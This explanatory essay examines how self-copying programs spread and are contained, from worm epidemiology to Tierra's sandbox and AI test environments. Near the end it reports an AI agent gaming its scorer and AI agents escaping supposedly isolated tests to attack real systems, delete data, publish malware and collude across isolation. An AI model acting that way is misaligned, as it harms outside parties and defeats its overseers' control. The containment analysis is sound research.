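In one containment scheme, the network counts how many different addresses each machine contacts over several weeks. A machine that reaches a set limit goes offline until somebody checks it for infection, and then its count restarts at zero. Ordinary use would rarely reach the limit. In a 30-day record of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 97 per cent contacted fewer than 100 addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

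Limiting a worm's scanning speed gives defenders more time but may not end the outbreak. At one scan per second, a copy of Code Red would need more than three hours on average to find a host. But if nobody removed it, it would still find about seven a day, so R would remain well above 1. A limit on the total number of scans can end the outbreak, even if the worm scans too slowly for anyone to notice.

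The scheme must cover almost every machine. Suppose the limit is 5,000 scans, but a copy on a machine that does not enforce it makes ten scans a second for a day, or 864,000 in all. That copy leaves about 72 successors. If one vulnerable machine in 120 does not enforce the limit, the average number of successors per copy rises above 1 and the worm can spread indefinitely. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may need universal deployment to be most effective.

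The calculation also fails if scans are not random. Code Red II, an unrelated worm released in August 2001, made three-eighths of its scans within its host's own block of 65,536 addresses. Suppose that block contains 65 vulnerable machines, about one per thousand addresses. A copy limited to 10,000 scans would make 3,750 of them there, enough to find three or four vulnerable machines, although the calculation for random scanning gives an R of only 0.84. This advantage lasts until the worm has infected the vulnerable machines in the block, but by then it may have reached other blocks.

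A scan limit works less well against a worm that starts with a prepared list of targets. Staniford and colleagues describe a worm whose author collects 10,000 to 50,000 promising addresses in advance. At each infection, the worm divides the list between parent and copy. If one address in ten is vulnerable, R passes 1 after about ten scans, and a limit in the thousands does nothing until the list runs out. The worm could therefore infect thousands of machines before it began scanning at random. In a later article with the same title, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2008) extended their model to worms that prefer nearby addresses, and limited scans to unused addresses instead of all scans. That may help against Code Red II, but a worm with a good list of targets would scan few unused addresses.

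### When new escapes keep arriving

The extinction condition applies to the descendants of copies that have already escaped. If a permitted population keeps producing new escapes, replicators can remain at large permanently even though every lineage dies out. Let *x*(*t*) be the number at large in week *t*, and suppose that each of them accounts for *m* copies on average the following week, including itself if it survives. If *a* new ones escape each week, then

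*x*(*t*+1) = *m*·*x*(*t*) + *a*

With *m* = 0.8 and *a* = 10, a population that starts at zero grows to 10, then 18, then 24.4, and levels off at 50. At that size, ten new escapes each week replace the fifth of the population that disappears. If *m* is below 1, the population settles at *a*/(1 − *m*). The same formula gives the average size of an outbreak, but here it gives the number at large at any one time, which does not fall to zero.

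Faster removal and fewer escapes both reduce the escaped population. Lowering *m* from 0.8 to 0.6 halves the level at which it settles, to 25, as does lowering *a* from 10 to 5. But if *m* rises to 0.95, a change that might be hard to detect, the population settles at 200. The number of escapes is also likely to grow with the permitted population. If a constant share escapes and the permitted population grows by five per cent a week, the escaped population will eventually grow by five per cent a week too, even though *m* is still 0.8. An operator who measured only how quickly escaped copies died out would miss this growth.

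A few surviving copies can restart an outbreak, as happened with Code Red. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC at the end of 19 July and could resume on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues report that machines with inaccurate clocks kept it going in between. By the end of 1 August, Moore, Shannon and claffy had seen about 275,000 addresses spreading it again. Many machines were still vulnerable and each copy could still leave more than one successor, so the surviving copies gave the outbreak another chance to start rather than settling at a low level.

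The worm grew more slowly in August, with β at about 0.7 per hour, down from 1.8. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable machines. But Moore, Shannon and claffy tested random samples of the machines infected in July and found that only 32 per cent had been repaired before the August outbreak. The direct test is better evidence of repairs. Some Internet providers had also blocked web traffic to stop the worm, which would lower β without any repairs and may explain some of the difference between the two estimates.

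### Doubling time and response time

R is β multiplied by the average survival time, so defenders who remove copies one at a time must do so within 1/β on average to keep R at or below 1. Simulations in *Internet Quarantine* support this rule. The simulated worm had Code Red's 360,000 potential hosts and made ten scans a second, which puts 1/β at 20 minutes. A blacklist that cut off each infected machine after a fixed delay contained the worm only if the delay was under 20 minutes. Slammer infected seven new hosts per copy per minute, so defenders would have had to remove each copy in less than nine seconds on average.

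Blocking the worm's recognisable code everywhere at once allows more time to react, because identifying the code once makes it possible to block every copy. In the simulations, this method held the Code Red-like worm to one per cent of hosts if the reaction took less than two hours. But a worm that made 1,000 scans a second required a reaction within two minutes.

Human defenders rarely respond that fast. Based on their experience with Code Red, the researchers assumed that administrators would routinely need at least 24 hours. By the doubling formula, a replicator that starts from one copy will stay below one per cent of 360,000 hosts for 24 hours if it takes at least two hours and two minutes to double. Slammer, doubling every 8.5 seconds, would have passed one per cent of its hosts in less than a minute and a half. Many sites blocked its traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks,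 but by then the worm had infected almost every host it could. The doubling times that researchers project for self-copying AI models can be compared with defenders' response times in the same way.

People can also stop a slow replicator by removing copies steadily, but only while the population is small enough. If a population grows by ten per cent a day and a team removes 100 copies a day, the population shrinks as long as it is below 1,000 copies. Above 1,000, it grows by more than the team can remove, and the gap widens every day. A team that starts late may therefore need to be many times larger to stop the same replicator.

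Patching vulnerable machines was slower still. In late July 2001, the share of machines patched against Code Red rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day, and it reached 64 per cent only after the worm had returned. If each copy finds 1.8 hosts an hour and survives for a day, then R, the number of new copies each copy makes, is 43. Patches would have to cover about 98 per cent of machines to bring R down to 1.

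Automatic defences can react fast enough to contain a worm, but they must also block almost every route it could take. In one set of simulations, the 100 best-connected Internet providers blocked the worm's code, leaving only about one per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines open. Even when the providers reacted in under a second, a worm making 100 scans a second could still reach at least 18 per cent of hosts within a day, because infected machines kept scanning and some of their scans got through on the open routes.

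*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* describes network equipment that can stop a scanning machine after fewer than ten scans and seldom blocks uninfected ones. Ten random scans give Slammer an R of about 0.0003, so the worm would die out if all its hosts were behind such equipment. But ten scans would be just enough to bring R to 1 for a worm with a target list that is right one time in ten.

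## The costs that fall on other people, networks and the environment

Someone who releases a worm onto a thousand servers pays to write it and perhaps to run the first copy, whereas renting those servers for a day would mean paying for a thousand server-days. The servers' owners pay for the rest. If the number of copies then doubles ten times, it reaches about a million at no further cost to the worm's author.

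Having to pay for computing also limits how much of it people ordinarily do. A researcher will not pay $10 an hour for a machine whose results are worth $5 an hour. Someone who releases a worm pays nothing for each further copy, so even a tiny gain makes the copy worthwhile to them, however much the owner of the infected machine loses. After the release, nobody decides whether each further copy is worth making.

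The total cost to others is *n*(*ct* + *k*) + *s*, where *n* is the number of hosts, *t* is the number of hours each host carries a copy, *c* is the value of the resources a copy uses per hour, *k* is the cost of removing a copy, and *s* is the harm to people who never hosted one. For mining software, *ct* is the main cost. For a small worm that steals passwords, *c* is close to zero and *k* is nearly all of the cost. Traffic floods and failures of shared software add to *s*.

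### Congested networks

Slammer's traffic overloaded some networks, and Welchia, a worm meant to remove another worm, congested networks as it searched for machines to infect. The costs of Mirai are better documented. It spread in 2016 among cameras, video recorders and routers that still had their factory passwords, and its creators rented out the infected devices for flooding websites with traffic. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, describes who bore the costs of one such attack on the site itself. About 24,000 devices sent it up to 620 gigabits a second.

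| Who paid | Cost |
|---|---|
| The customer who ordered the attack | A few hundred dollars |
| Owners of the 24,000 devices | About $324,000, or $13.50 each (estimate) |
| Akamai, which was protecting the site for free | Millions of dollars if it had continued (its own estimate) |
| Other people on the congested lines | Not measured |

Akamai dropped the site because the traffic was starting to hurt its paying customers. The figure for device owners comes from four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who infected devices with an isolated copy of Mirai and measured the electricity and bandwidth it used. The extra electricity was almost negligible. Most of the $324,000 is an estimate of the value of the extra bandwidth, and Krebs suspects it is too high, since most owners pay a flat rate. The researchers reply that providers still have to supply the bandwidth and will probably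 recover the cost through higher fees, which would spread the loss to subscribers who own no infected device. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, the owners would have lost roughly a hundred times what the customer paid for the attack.

A loss of $13.50 gives an owner little reason to replace a camera, and the manufacturer loses nothing. This helps explain why Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* finds that Mirai's method still works, largely unchanged, nearly ten years after the code leaked. The devices are the same kinds as before, but there are more of them.

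### Stolen processing and electricity

Cryptocurrency miners earn new coins by running large numbers of calculations. *SoK* (2021), a survey of malicious mining software, defines cryptojacking as using a victim's computing power to mine without consent. The victim pays for the extra electricity, and their machine runs much more slowly. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, adds that constant heavy use shortens the hardware's life and that victims often don't notice the mining for a long time.

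*End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) compares what a website earned by mining in a browser with what the mining cost the laptop's owner. On the one laptop tested, the extra battery drain cost the owner about 0.45 cents, seven times what the website earned. Somebody mining honestly on that laptop would lose money and soon give up, but the website could continue because the owner paid the cost. The ratio depends on the machine and on the prices of coins and electricity. The script did not copy itself, but a self-copying miner would impose the same kind of cost on every host.

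Fraud against cloud providers shows a similar gap between the victim's loss and the perpetrator's gain, on a larger scale. According to the US Department of Justice, a man named Parks used false identities in 2021 to obtain more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers, and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency with it. He also had no self-copying program. The ROME agent mined on computers provided for its training, so the costs fell mainly on its own developers.

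AI agents that carry their own model would use far more power than Mirai did. Suppose 10,000 copies each run on a separate machine that draws one kilowatt, roughly what a server with one large AI processor needs. Together they draw 10 megawatts, or 240 megawatt-hours a day. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the machines' owners pay $24,000 a day, or $2.40 per copy. If generating each kilowatt-hour releases 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide, the copies add 108 tonnes a day, which affects people with no connection to the machines. These figures exclude cooling, which would raise them, and assume the machines would otherwise be off. If each machine would instead have idled at 400 watts, the replicator adds only 144 of the 240 megawatt-hours.

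The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.1 million megawatt-hours a day. The 10,000 copies would add about 0.02 per cent to that. The increase is negligible globally, but a university that hosted a few hundred copies would notice it in its electricity bill. To match the consumption of all data centres, the copies would have to double between 12 and 13 more times, to about 47 million, and the replicator would probably run out of suitable machines first.

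### The time of people who clean up

The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers download packages of reusable JavaScript code. Installing one package usually installs others that it depends on, and until 2026 npm also ran any installation scripts they contained by default. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access tokens, strings that let software log in on somebody's behalf. It published what it found on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. If it found an npm token, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the token could change and published the new versions.

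KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the first package appears to have changed on 14 September 2025, and that at least 187 were infected two days later. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says that GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads containing known signs of the worm. A new version appeared on 24 November. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* explains that it could infect up to 100 packages per victim. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages with more than 20 million downloads a week.

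Several worms of 2026 used the same method. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes one that began with 19 packages whose names imitated popular tools. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* covers the next worm, whose source code was on GitHub a day after the attack began. ChainDrop followed in August, with 2,212 malicious releases according to LINUX.ORG.RU's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). The Mini Shai-Hulud count below comes from TecnoAndroid's *Worm npm testmetest*.

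| Worm | First seen | Malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | More than 500 |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | November 2025 | 796 |
| SANDWORM_MODE | February 2026 | 19 |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | May 2026 | 314 |
| ChainDrop | August 2026 | 444 |

Package counts are a poor measure of how much work the victims had to do. CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reports more than 26,000 exposed GitHub repositories within a day in November, but Kroll points out that the worm often created several for one developer. Techzine's *Shai-Hulud 2.0’s impact appears vast as NPM ecosystem struggles to cope* cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that 400,000 secrets were stolen. That is a raw count and may include duplicates and passwords that no longer worked.

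The software company Trigger.dev published an account of an infection that began on the evening of 24 November, when one of its engineers installed a package while trying out a new project. Over the next 17 hours, an intruder used the engineer's stolen login to copy the company's repositories 669 times. Then, in ten minutes, the intruder overwrote 199 branches (separate lines of work on the code) in 16 repositories. Staff noticed within about five minutes and cut off access four minutes later. Restoring the branches took seven hours. The next day the engineer found that the intruder might also have taken a key to customers' repositories, so the company replaced the key, searched its records for misuse and wrote to the customers who might be affected. It then changed its package manager, its publishing system and the protection on every repository. It never found out which package had infected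 the engineer's machine.

Trigger.dev suspects that a person did the overwriting by hand, since other victims reported nothing like it. Its packages never carried the worm, because the engineer's machine held no npm token. The infection therefore made no further copies through npm and added nothing to the worm's R, but the company lost days of work. If 5,000 developers each lost one eight-hour day, the total would be 40,000 hours, about 20 years of work for one person. The number of developers and the time each lost are both assumptions, and one day is probably too low for a serious case, judging by Trigger.dev's account.

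Installing an infected package can put developers at risk even if they never use it. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, quotes advice to treat any installation as a possible theft of passwords, replace them all and check the logs for intruders. Newer versions of the worm make this advice risky to follow. The May 2026 worm left a program running that checked the stolen token and deleted the owner's home directory if the owner cancelled the token. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports a similar mechanism in an infected package that appeared on 8 October 2026. Researchers caught that package about 11 minutes after publication, but anybody who had already installed it would have needed to disconnect or back up the machine before cancelling the token. The November 2025 version also contained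 a deletion routine, which ran only when the worm could neither spread nor send out data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the evidence does not show the routine ran on every infected machine.

Finding the copies also takes work. A worm called testmetest, from autumn 2026, hid in files of about 13 megabytes, which GitHub's search does not index. Analysts at the security company JFrog first found traces in 26 repositories, then in 42 after listing the stored files directly. All ten encoded variants they found unpacked to the same program. Old copies also come back. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that an already documented payload turned up in four new package releases after a gap of 111 days.

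Interrupted work can cost more than repairs. In 2017 WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, forced Britain's National Health Service to cancel 19,000 appointments. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites an official estimate that the attack cost the service £92 million. The patients did not own the infected computers and had no say in how hospitals maintained them.

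Measures to prevent worms also inconvenience people whom no worm ever reached. According to GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, important npm accounts now become read-only for 72 hours after their email address changes, and a new version of npm runs installation scripts only if the user approves them. Some popular packages need those scripts. GitHub's automatic update tool also waits three days before proposing a new release, but proposes security fixes at once. These delays are probably worth accepting, but they affect every npm user because a few people released worms.

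### Crowding out and dependence

A replicator can harm other software without changing its code. In the digital soup experiments, programs that copied themselves took the places of programs that solved tasks. Something comparable happened in the npm registry in November 2025, when a worm called IndonesianFoods published 44,000 packages, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline (Muncaster). A registry has plenty of disk space, but legitimate packages have to compete with the copies for useful names, places in search results and the attention of the people who check new packages, all of which are scarce.

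A worm does more damage when it infects a component that many other packages depend on. ChainDrop began with the compromised account of one maintainer of keyv, a library for storing data. LINUX.ORG.RU reports that 1,703 other packages depend on keyv. Muncaster puts the monthly installs of all the affected packages at two billion. This figure measures how widely the packages are used and would overstate the number of infections, because many installs are automatic repeats and most would have fetched a clean version. The infected releases also carried valid signatures from GitHub's build system, because the worm had published them through the normal channel. These signatures are meant to help users decide which packages to trust, so their misuse made them less useful for every other package.

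An attack can also harm people who installed nothing, by disrupting a service they depend on. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that the operators of a Mirai network attacked Sony's PlayStation service in 2016 and in the process hit Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses. Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became unreachable for many users in the United States and Europe. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, a figure that excludes losses to everyone else who relied on Dyn.

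### Machines that copy themselves

The costs that self-copying machines might impose on others are still hypothetical. Engineers have built robots that assembled replicas of themselves from prepared modules, and facilities that build robots from evolved designs. But no 3D printer can yet make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers, Meynen and Nyholm name three risks that might arise if that changed.

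First, a growing population of robots could use up an area's space, energy and raw materials, including air and water. If the population started with one 10-kilogram robot and doubled every month, after 20 months there would be about a million robots, containing more than 10,000 tonnes of material that other people might have wanted to use.

The second risk is maladaptation, in which robots evolve a harmful way of doing their assigned job. Robots that need stone might take houses apart, and robots that need rubber might cut up car tyres. Like the evolved circuits and programs, these robots would be exploiting a loophole in how they are scored, but in their case doing so can damage other people's property.

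The third risk, domination, is that robots come to surpass people intellectually, physically or in emotional stability, and begin to arrange human life, perhaps kindly, much as parents do for children. People would lose autonomy even if nobody was hurt. Domination requires much stronger assumptions than the other two risks. Multiplication requires only copying and enough material, and maladaptation requires selection on an incomplete score. Domination also requires robots to become better than people at running things, and the paper offers an analogy but does not explain how selection would produce this.

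"Artificial Living Plants" (1956), by the mathematician Edward Moore, proposed machines that would stand on the seashore, take materials from air, water and soil, and use sunlight to build copies of themselves. People would harvest them for their parts. Later models might float on the ocean or occupy deserts. This was a thought experiment, since no one could build such machines at the time, but Moore meant it as a practical proposal. He chose places that industry hardly used, which would reduce the harm to others but not remove it, since fishing boats and coastal towns use the shore too. Harvesting would also limit the number of machines, but if demand for the parts fell, it would stop being profitable and the machines would keep copying themselves.

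Robert Freitas (2000) analysed a much worse case, in which microscopic machines consume living matter to make more of themselves. No such machine exists, so his results are theoretical. He assumed that converting each kilogram takes about 100 megajoules, which ends up as heat. Machines that converted a tonne an hour would therefore give off about 28 megawatts, nearly three times as much as the 10,000 computers above, and doubling their speed would double the heat. Freitas calculated that machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume all its living matter, and that faster ones would be hotter and easier to detect.

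The result depends directly on the figure of 100 megajoules. A design that wasted a tenth as much heat could work ten times as fast at the same temperature. Waste heat also does little to reveal a slow outbreak, or one that is still small and easiest to stop. Freitas thought that watchful authorities could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond, but that assumes someone funds the monitoring.

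### Charging for resources

If replicators spread because copies are free to whoever releases them, one remedy is to charge for each copy. Ray suggested a similar charge when he proposed to run Tierra on many computers linked by the internet. In *Containment* (1995), he planned to cap how much each digital organism could send, so that a mutant could not flood the network, and to have the researchers monitor total traffic. If traffic proved too heavy, they would charge organisms for network access, so that the organisms would evolve to use less.

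The charge would work through selection. Suppose it is taken in processor time, with a copy requiring 800 units and each message adding 10. An organism that sends 20 messages per copy needs 1,000 units, while one that sends none needs 800 and makes copies 25 per cent faster. If the messages bring no advantage, the ratio of the quieter type to the other will grow a thousandfold in about 31 rounds. But selection would also favour an organism that avoided the charge. One of Ray's programs evolved a way to double its share of processor time, so the meter has to be somewhere the organisms cannot affect it.

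Blockchains such as Ethereum, networks of computers that all run the same programs and keep the same records, charge for every instruction in units called gas. Under Ethereum's 2025 fees, an addition cost 3 units and storing a new value cost at least 20,000. Whoever starts a program sets a maximum in advance and pays for the gas in Ethereum's own currency. If the gas runs out, the program stops and the network undoes its changes, but the user still pays. A program therefore cannot loop forever, and copying is expensive. Creating a new program cost 32,000 units plus 200 for each byte of code, so somebody would have had to pay for at least 232,000 units each time a 1,000-byte program copied itself.

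Metering fails when a replicator can steal what it would otherwise have to buy. Cloud computing is already metered, but ChainDrop searched its hosts for logins to the major cloud services. When a copy runs on a stolen account, the account's owner is billed. SANDWORM_MODE took the keys to cryptocurrency wallets within seconds of installation. A replicator with such a key could pay Ethereum's fees with stolen money, and the network could not detect the theft. ChainDrop also avoided paying Ethereum fees for each host, because its copies read their instructions from the blockchain, and the network charges for writing data but not for reading it.

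A cap is harder to evade than a price, because a thief cannot take more than the account allows. In September 2025, the first Shai-Hulud worm was sending stolen data to an address that stopped working, apparently because it had reached a rate limit. If each account is capped at $50 a day, a thousand stolen accounts can lose at most $50,000 a day in total, which a single uncapped account could lose. But the worm gains more accounts as it spreads, so the maximum loss still grows in proportion to the number of victims.

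## Isolation in virtual machines and sealed test environments

Isolation is meant to keep a replicator from reaching other machines at all, while charges and caps limit what it takes from the machines it reaches. *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992) describes how Ray first planned to isolate his organisms with hardware. He would write them in the machine code of a real personal computer, keep that computer off the network, and put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. But if anyone had moved an organism to another computer of the same type, through carelessness or malice, it would have worked there too.

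Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer, who studied artificial life at Los Alamos, suggested that Ray invent a computer and simulate it on a real one. He could then write the organisms in a language that no real processor could run.

### How an interpreter contains a program

Tierra's virtual computer is a program called an interpreter. An organism is a string of numbers from 0 to 31. The interpreter reads each number in turn, looks up which of Tierra's 32 instructions it stands for, and makes the corresponding change to the simulated memory or processor. The real processor runs only the interpreter's code and treats the organism as data.

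If somebody copied an organism to another computer and ran it directly on an Intel processor of the time, the processor would interpret the numbers 0 to 31 almost entirely as additions, subtractions, logical operations and instructions that save or load a register. None of the 32 numbers encodes an ordinary jump, so the code could not form the loop that the ancestor uses to copy itself.

Mutation does not help the organism escape, because every mutant is still made from the same 32 instructions that Ray allowed. If none of them opens a file, no variant can open one, however long evolution continues. This holds only as long as the interpreter itself does not evolve. Ofria's test in Avida was a weaker barrier, because programs could pass it by behaving differently while it ran.

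"Virtual machine" more often means software that imitates a real computer closely enough to run ordinary programs. Cloud companies use them to keep their customers' programs apart. The machines limit what a program inside can reach, but a program that gets out, unlike Tierra's organisms, can run on other computers of the same type.

### Ray's reserve for digital organisms

Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, asked the owners of thousands of networked computers to run Tierra in the background. On a single machine, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that only copied itself quickly would outcompete anything more complicated. Ray hoped that a large network, where the supply of processor time kept changing, would reward more complex behaviour. Ray (1997), in *Digital Biodiversity Reserve*, imagined organisms migrating around the planet every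 day to stay on the night side, where sleeping users left their computers idle.

The organisms would have no direct access to the internet. When an organism executed a communication instruction, the simulation software would send its data to another Tierra installation over a channel that connected only participating machines. The organism could supply any address, but the software would replace it with the closest match on a list of participants. Ray's plan also capped traffic. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project's safety.

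The list of participants was a possible weak point. Organisms could not name a machine outside the list, but if an unlisted machine sent a message to a Tierra installation, the software added it to the list without anyone's approval.

*Containment* defends the design by comparing it with electronic mail. Ray argued that people are beyond control and sometimes malicious, yet their messages do not cause problems on the network because they are just data. The comparison works for machines that relay a message without running it, but it fails for the receiving machine, because organisms could send their own executable code to another installation, which would then run it. A closer comparison would be a mail program that runs every attachment on arrival and relies entirely for its safety on an interpreter that limits what the attachment can do.

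Mail was also more dangerous than Ray suggested. In 1988 the Internet Worm entered some computers through a flaw in a common mail program, which let a message carry commands for the receiving machine to run. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread as an email attachment that, when opened, mailed itself to the recipient's contacts. In both cases the network carried the messages as data, as Ray said, but the receiving computer then ran their contents.

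### What the network experiment became

Ray's team started with four machines in May 1996. The system ran for five days with mutation switched off, but soon crashed with mutation on, because the interpreter tried to use memory that did not belong to it and the operating system stopped it. Mutants had used new instructions in untested ways, which exposed faults in several of those instructions. Faults of this kind can sometimes let data overwrite the program that is handling it, although nothing escaped in this case. An evolving population is likely to find such faults eventually, because it keeps producing new combinations of instructions for as long as it runs.

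From November 1996 to February 1997, the team ran tests on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States, Belgium, England and Switzerland. Nobody reported an organism running outside Tierra, but the organisms still caused trouble for other people through the channel they were allowed to use.

An organism in Tierra could request data from other machines on their speed and the number of organisms they held. The ancestor sent requests only when its information was out of date. Some mutations broke the check on the information's age, and organisms with those mutations sent requests much more often. In the early stages of evolution, this traffic grew by two or three orders of magnitude. The team responded by making each request take ten times as much processor time. But on 14 February 1997 somebody complained that Tierra was congesting the network, and the team went back to testing inside its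 own institute.

One cause of the flooding was a bug that stopped a machine from receiving messages. When all the organisms on such a machine had died, its simulated processor ran random code, in which about one instruction in 64 sent a request. The machine could then flood the others with requests for up to 24 hours. No organism caused this, so limits on organisms would not have prevented it. The team eventually removed the instruction from Tierra's language. Only someone who controls the interpreter can remove an ability from every organism at once, including those that have not evolved yet.

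Ray's cap on each organism could not limit Tierra's total traffic, which also grew with the number of organisms. In a full-scale test in August 1997, Tierra overloaded the lines into sites with slow connections and made up as much as half of the traffic at some other sites. The team decided to send all traffic between sites through servers that would measure and limit it.

The tests also raised a question of consent. Two users asked the team to remove Tierra from their machines, perhaps because they had noticed that the processor was always busy. The team then made Tierra sleep for twenty minutes after each keystroke or mouse movement. This made the program less of a nuisance, but it also made users less likely to notice it and object.

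In early tests, more than 90 per cent of organisms that tried to move to another machine got lost on the way, and organisms quickly evolved to reproduce only on their own machine. If nine out of ten migrants die, a variant that keeps its offspring on its own machine leaves ten times as many survivors as one that sends them all away. The team then repaired the connections and added a routine that periodically killed every organism on a machine, so that a lineage could last only if some of its members moved. Defenders who clean infected computers one at a time may unintentionally create the same pressure to spread.

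The largest network in the tests of spring 1997 had 156 machines, far fewer than the thousands Ray had hoped for. In November 1997, on sixty machines, digital organisms for the first time kept their ability to sense network conditions through a long period of evolution. The organisms that seeded the network, described in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999), each developed ten "cells", or parallel threads of execution, two for reproduction and eight for gathering information.

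### What isolation depends on

Isolation in an interpreter depends on three conditions. The interpreter must work correctly, and the crashes of 1996 showed that this is hard to guarantee. There must be no other channel between the inside and the outside, and no person or program may take the results out and run them.

Thompson's and Layzell's circuits used physical channels that nobody had planned. Organisms in an interpreter cannot pick up radio signals, but they can still be connected to their surroundings in ways the designer did not foresee. According to Ray's proposal, the organisms would be unable to sense the real machines. In practice they could read how fast Tierra was running on each machine, which depended on what else the machine was doing. In May 1997, the speed on eight of 29 machines roughly doubled for a moment about every 65 minutes, whenever another researcher's program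 that shared the processors paused. The leak was harmless, but it let information about that program into an environment that was supposed to be closed.

Ray planned for organisms to leave the virtual machine. He proposed that people capture useful ones, breed them and sell them as software. He expected that they would probably need to "neuter" the organisms first so that they could not multiply, and to keep them in an environment without mutation. He also suggested translating them into code that ran directly on the user's machine, for speed. The interpreter would then no longer contain them. A translated organism would have the same access to the user's machine as an ordinary program, even if the neutering had failed or the code did something else that nobody had noticed.

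Someone could also take the organism and the interpreter together, which would make a working replicator on any computer that can run the interpreter. Tierra's language was a good barrier partly because few machines had Tierra installed.

### Replicators outside the barrier

*unit* (Liedle, 2026) describes a self-copying program that runs as an ordinary process on real machines. Anyone can install it. It finds other copies over the internet, exchanges small programs with them, and reproduces by starting a new process that inherits the parent's commands and state. The small programs evolve, and a copy that receives a good one from another machine adds it to its own population. A password between machines is optional.

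Liedle still relies partly on an interpreter, because the evolving programs are written in Forth, a simple programming language that each unit interprets. But Tierra's original 32 instructions could affect only the simulated computer, while *unit* has 309 built-in commands, some of which use the network or start new processes. Liedle lists the ingredients for mutation as numbers, arithmetic, operations on stored values and control of the order of execution. If the list is complete, programs that evolve from them cannot use the more powerful commands, as long as nobody adds to the list.

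Each unit also has an energy budget, which slows reproduction without capping the population. Reproduction uses 200 units of energy, and the child starts with as much energy as its parent has left. If a parent with 1,000 units reproduces, both copies end up with 800, and the total rises to 1,600. Every copy also gains one unit per tick of its clock without doing anything, so even a copy with no energy can reproduce again after 200 ticks. Liedle suggests dividing the energy between parent and child in a later version.

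So far *unit* seems to pose little danger. Its main demonstration is the evolution of a short program that calculates the tenth Fibonacci number, and moving a whole organism from one machine to another is still a goal. Liedle is the only source for these results.

AI agents that write software use Python and other common languages, which need no special interpreter. Many servers already run these languages, so the agents' code still works if it leaves the test environment. Containment therefore depends on the environment's permissions and on which network connections it blocks.

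The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a programming agent that rewrites its own code. A fixed language model proposes a change to the agent, and software tests the new version on programming tasks. An archive keeps the versions that still work, as possible parents for later ones. The researchers ran every version in an isolated environment with a time limit. The archive also recorded each version's lineage and what changed at each step. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which probably limits casual copying for now.

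In one experiment, the researchers asked for a version that would stop inventing the results of tools it had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect invented results. Isolation did not prevent this because the version never left its environment, but the researchers could use the lineage record to look up exactly what it had changed.

### Test environments that reached real systems

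In 2026 several AI agents affected real computers during tests that were supposed to be isolated. The agents were AI models that their developers had started on hacking exercises, not evolving replicators. These cases therefore provide evidence about how well isolation works in practice, but little about how replicators spread.

Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, reported four incidents involving seven test runs.

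| Model | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into other organisations' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |

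Misconfigured environments caused all four incidents. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Each involved a single copy of the model working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt by the model to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done.

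The false instruction probably made matters worse, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to be careful, and Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

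The failures were rare and hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It missed a set of records from runs that also had internet access. In the fourth incident, the environment leaked in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

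OpenAI's case involved far more agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test and meant to isolate them from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack.

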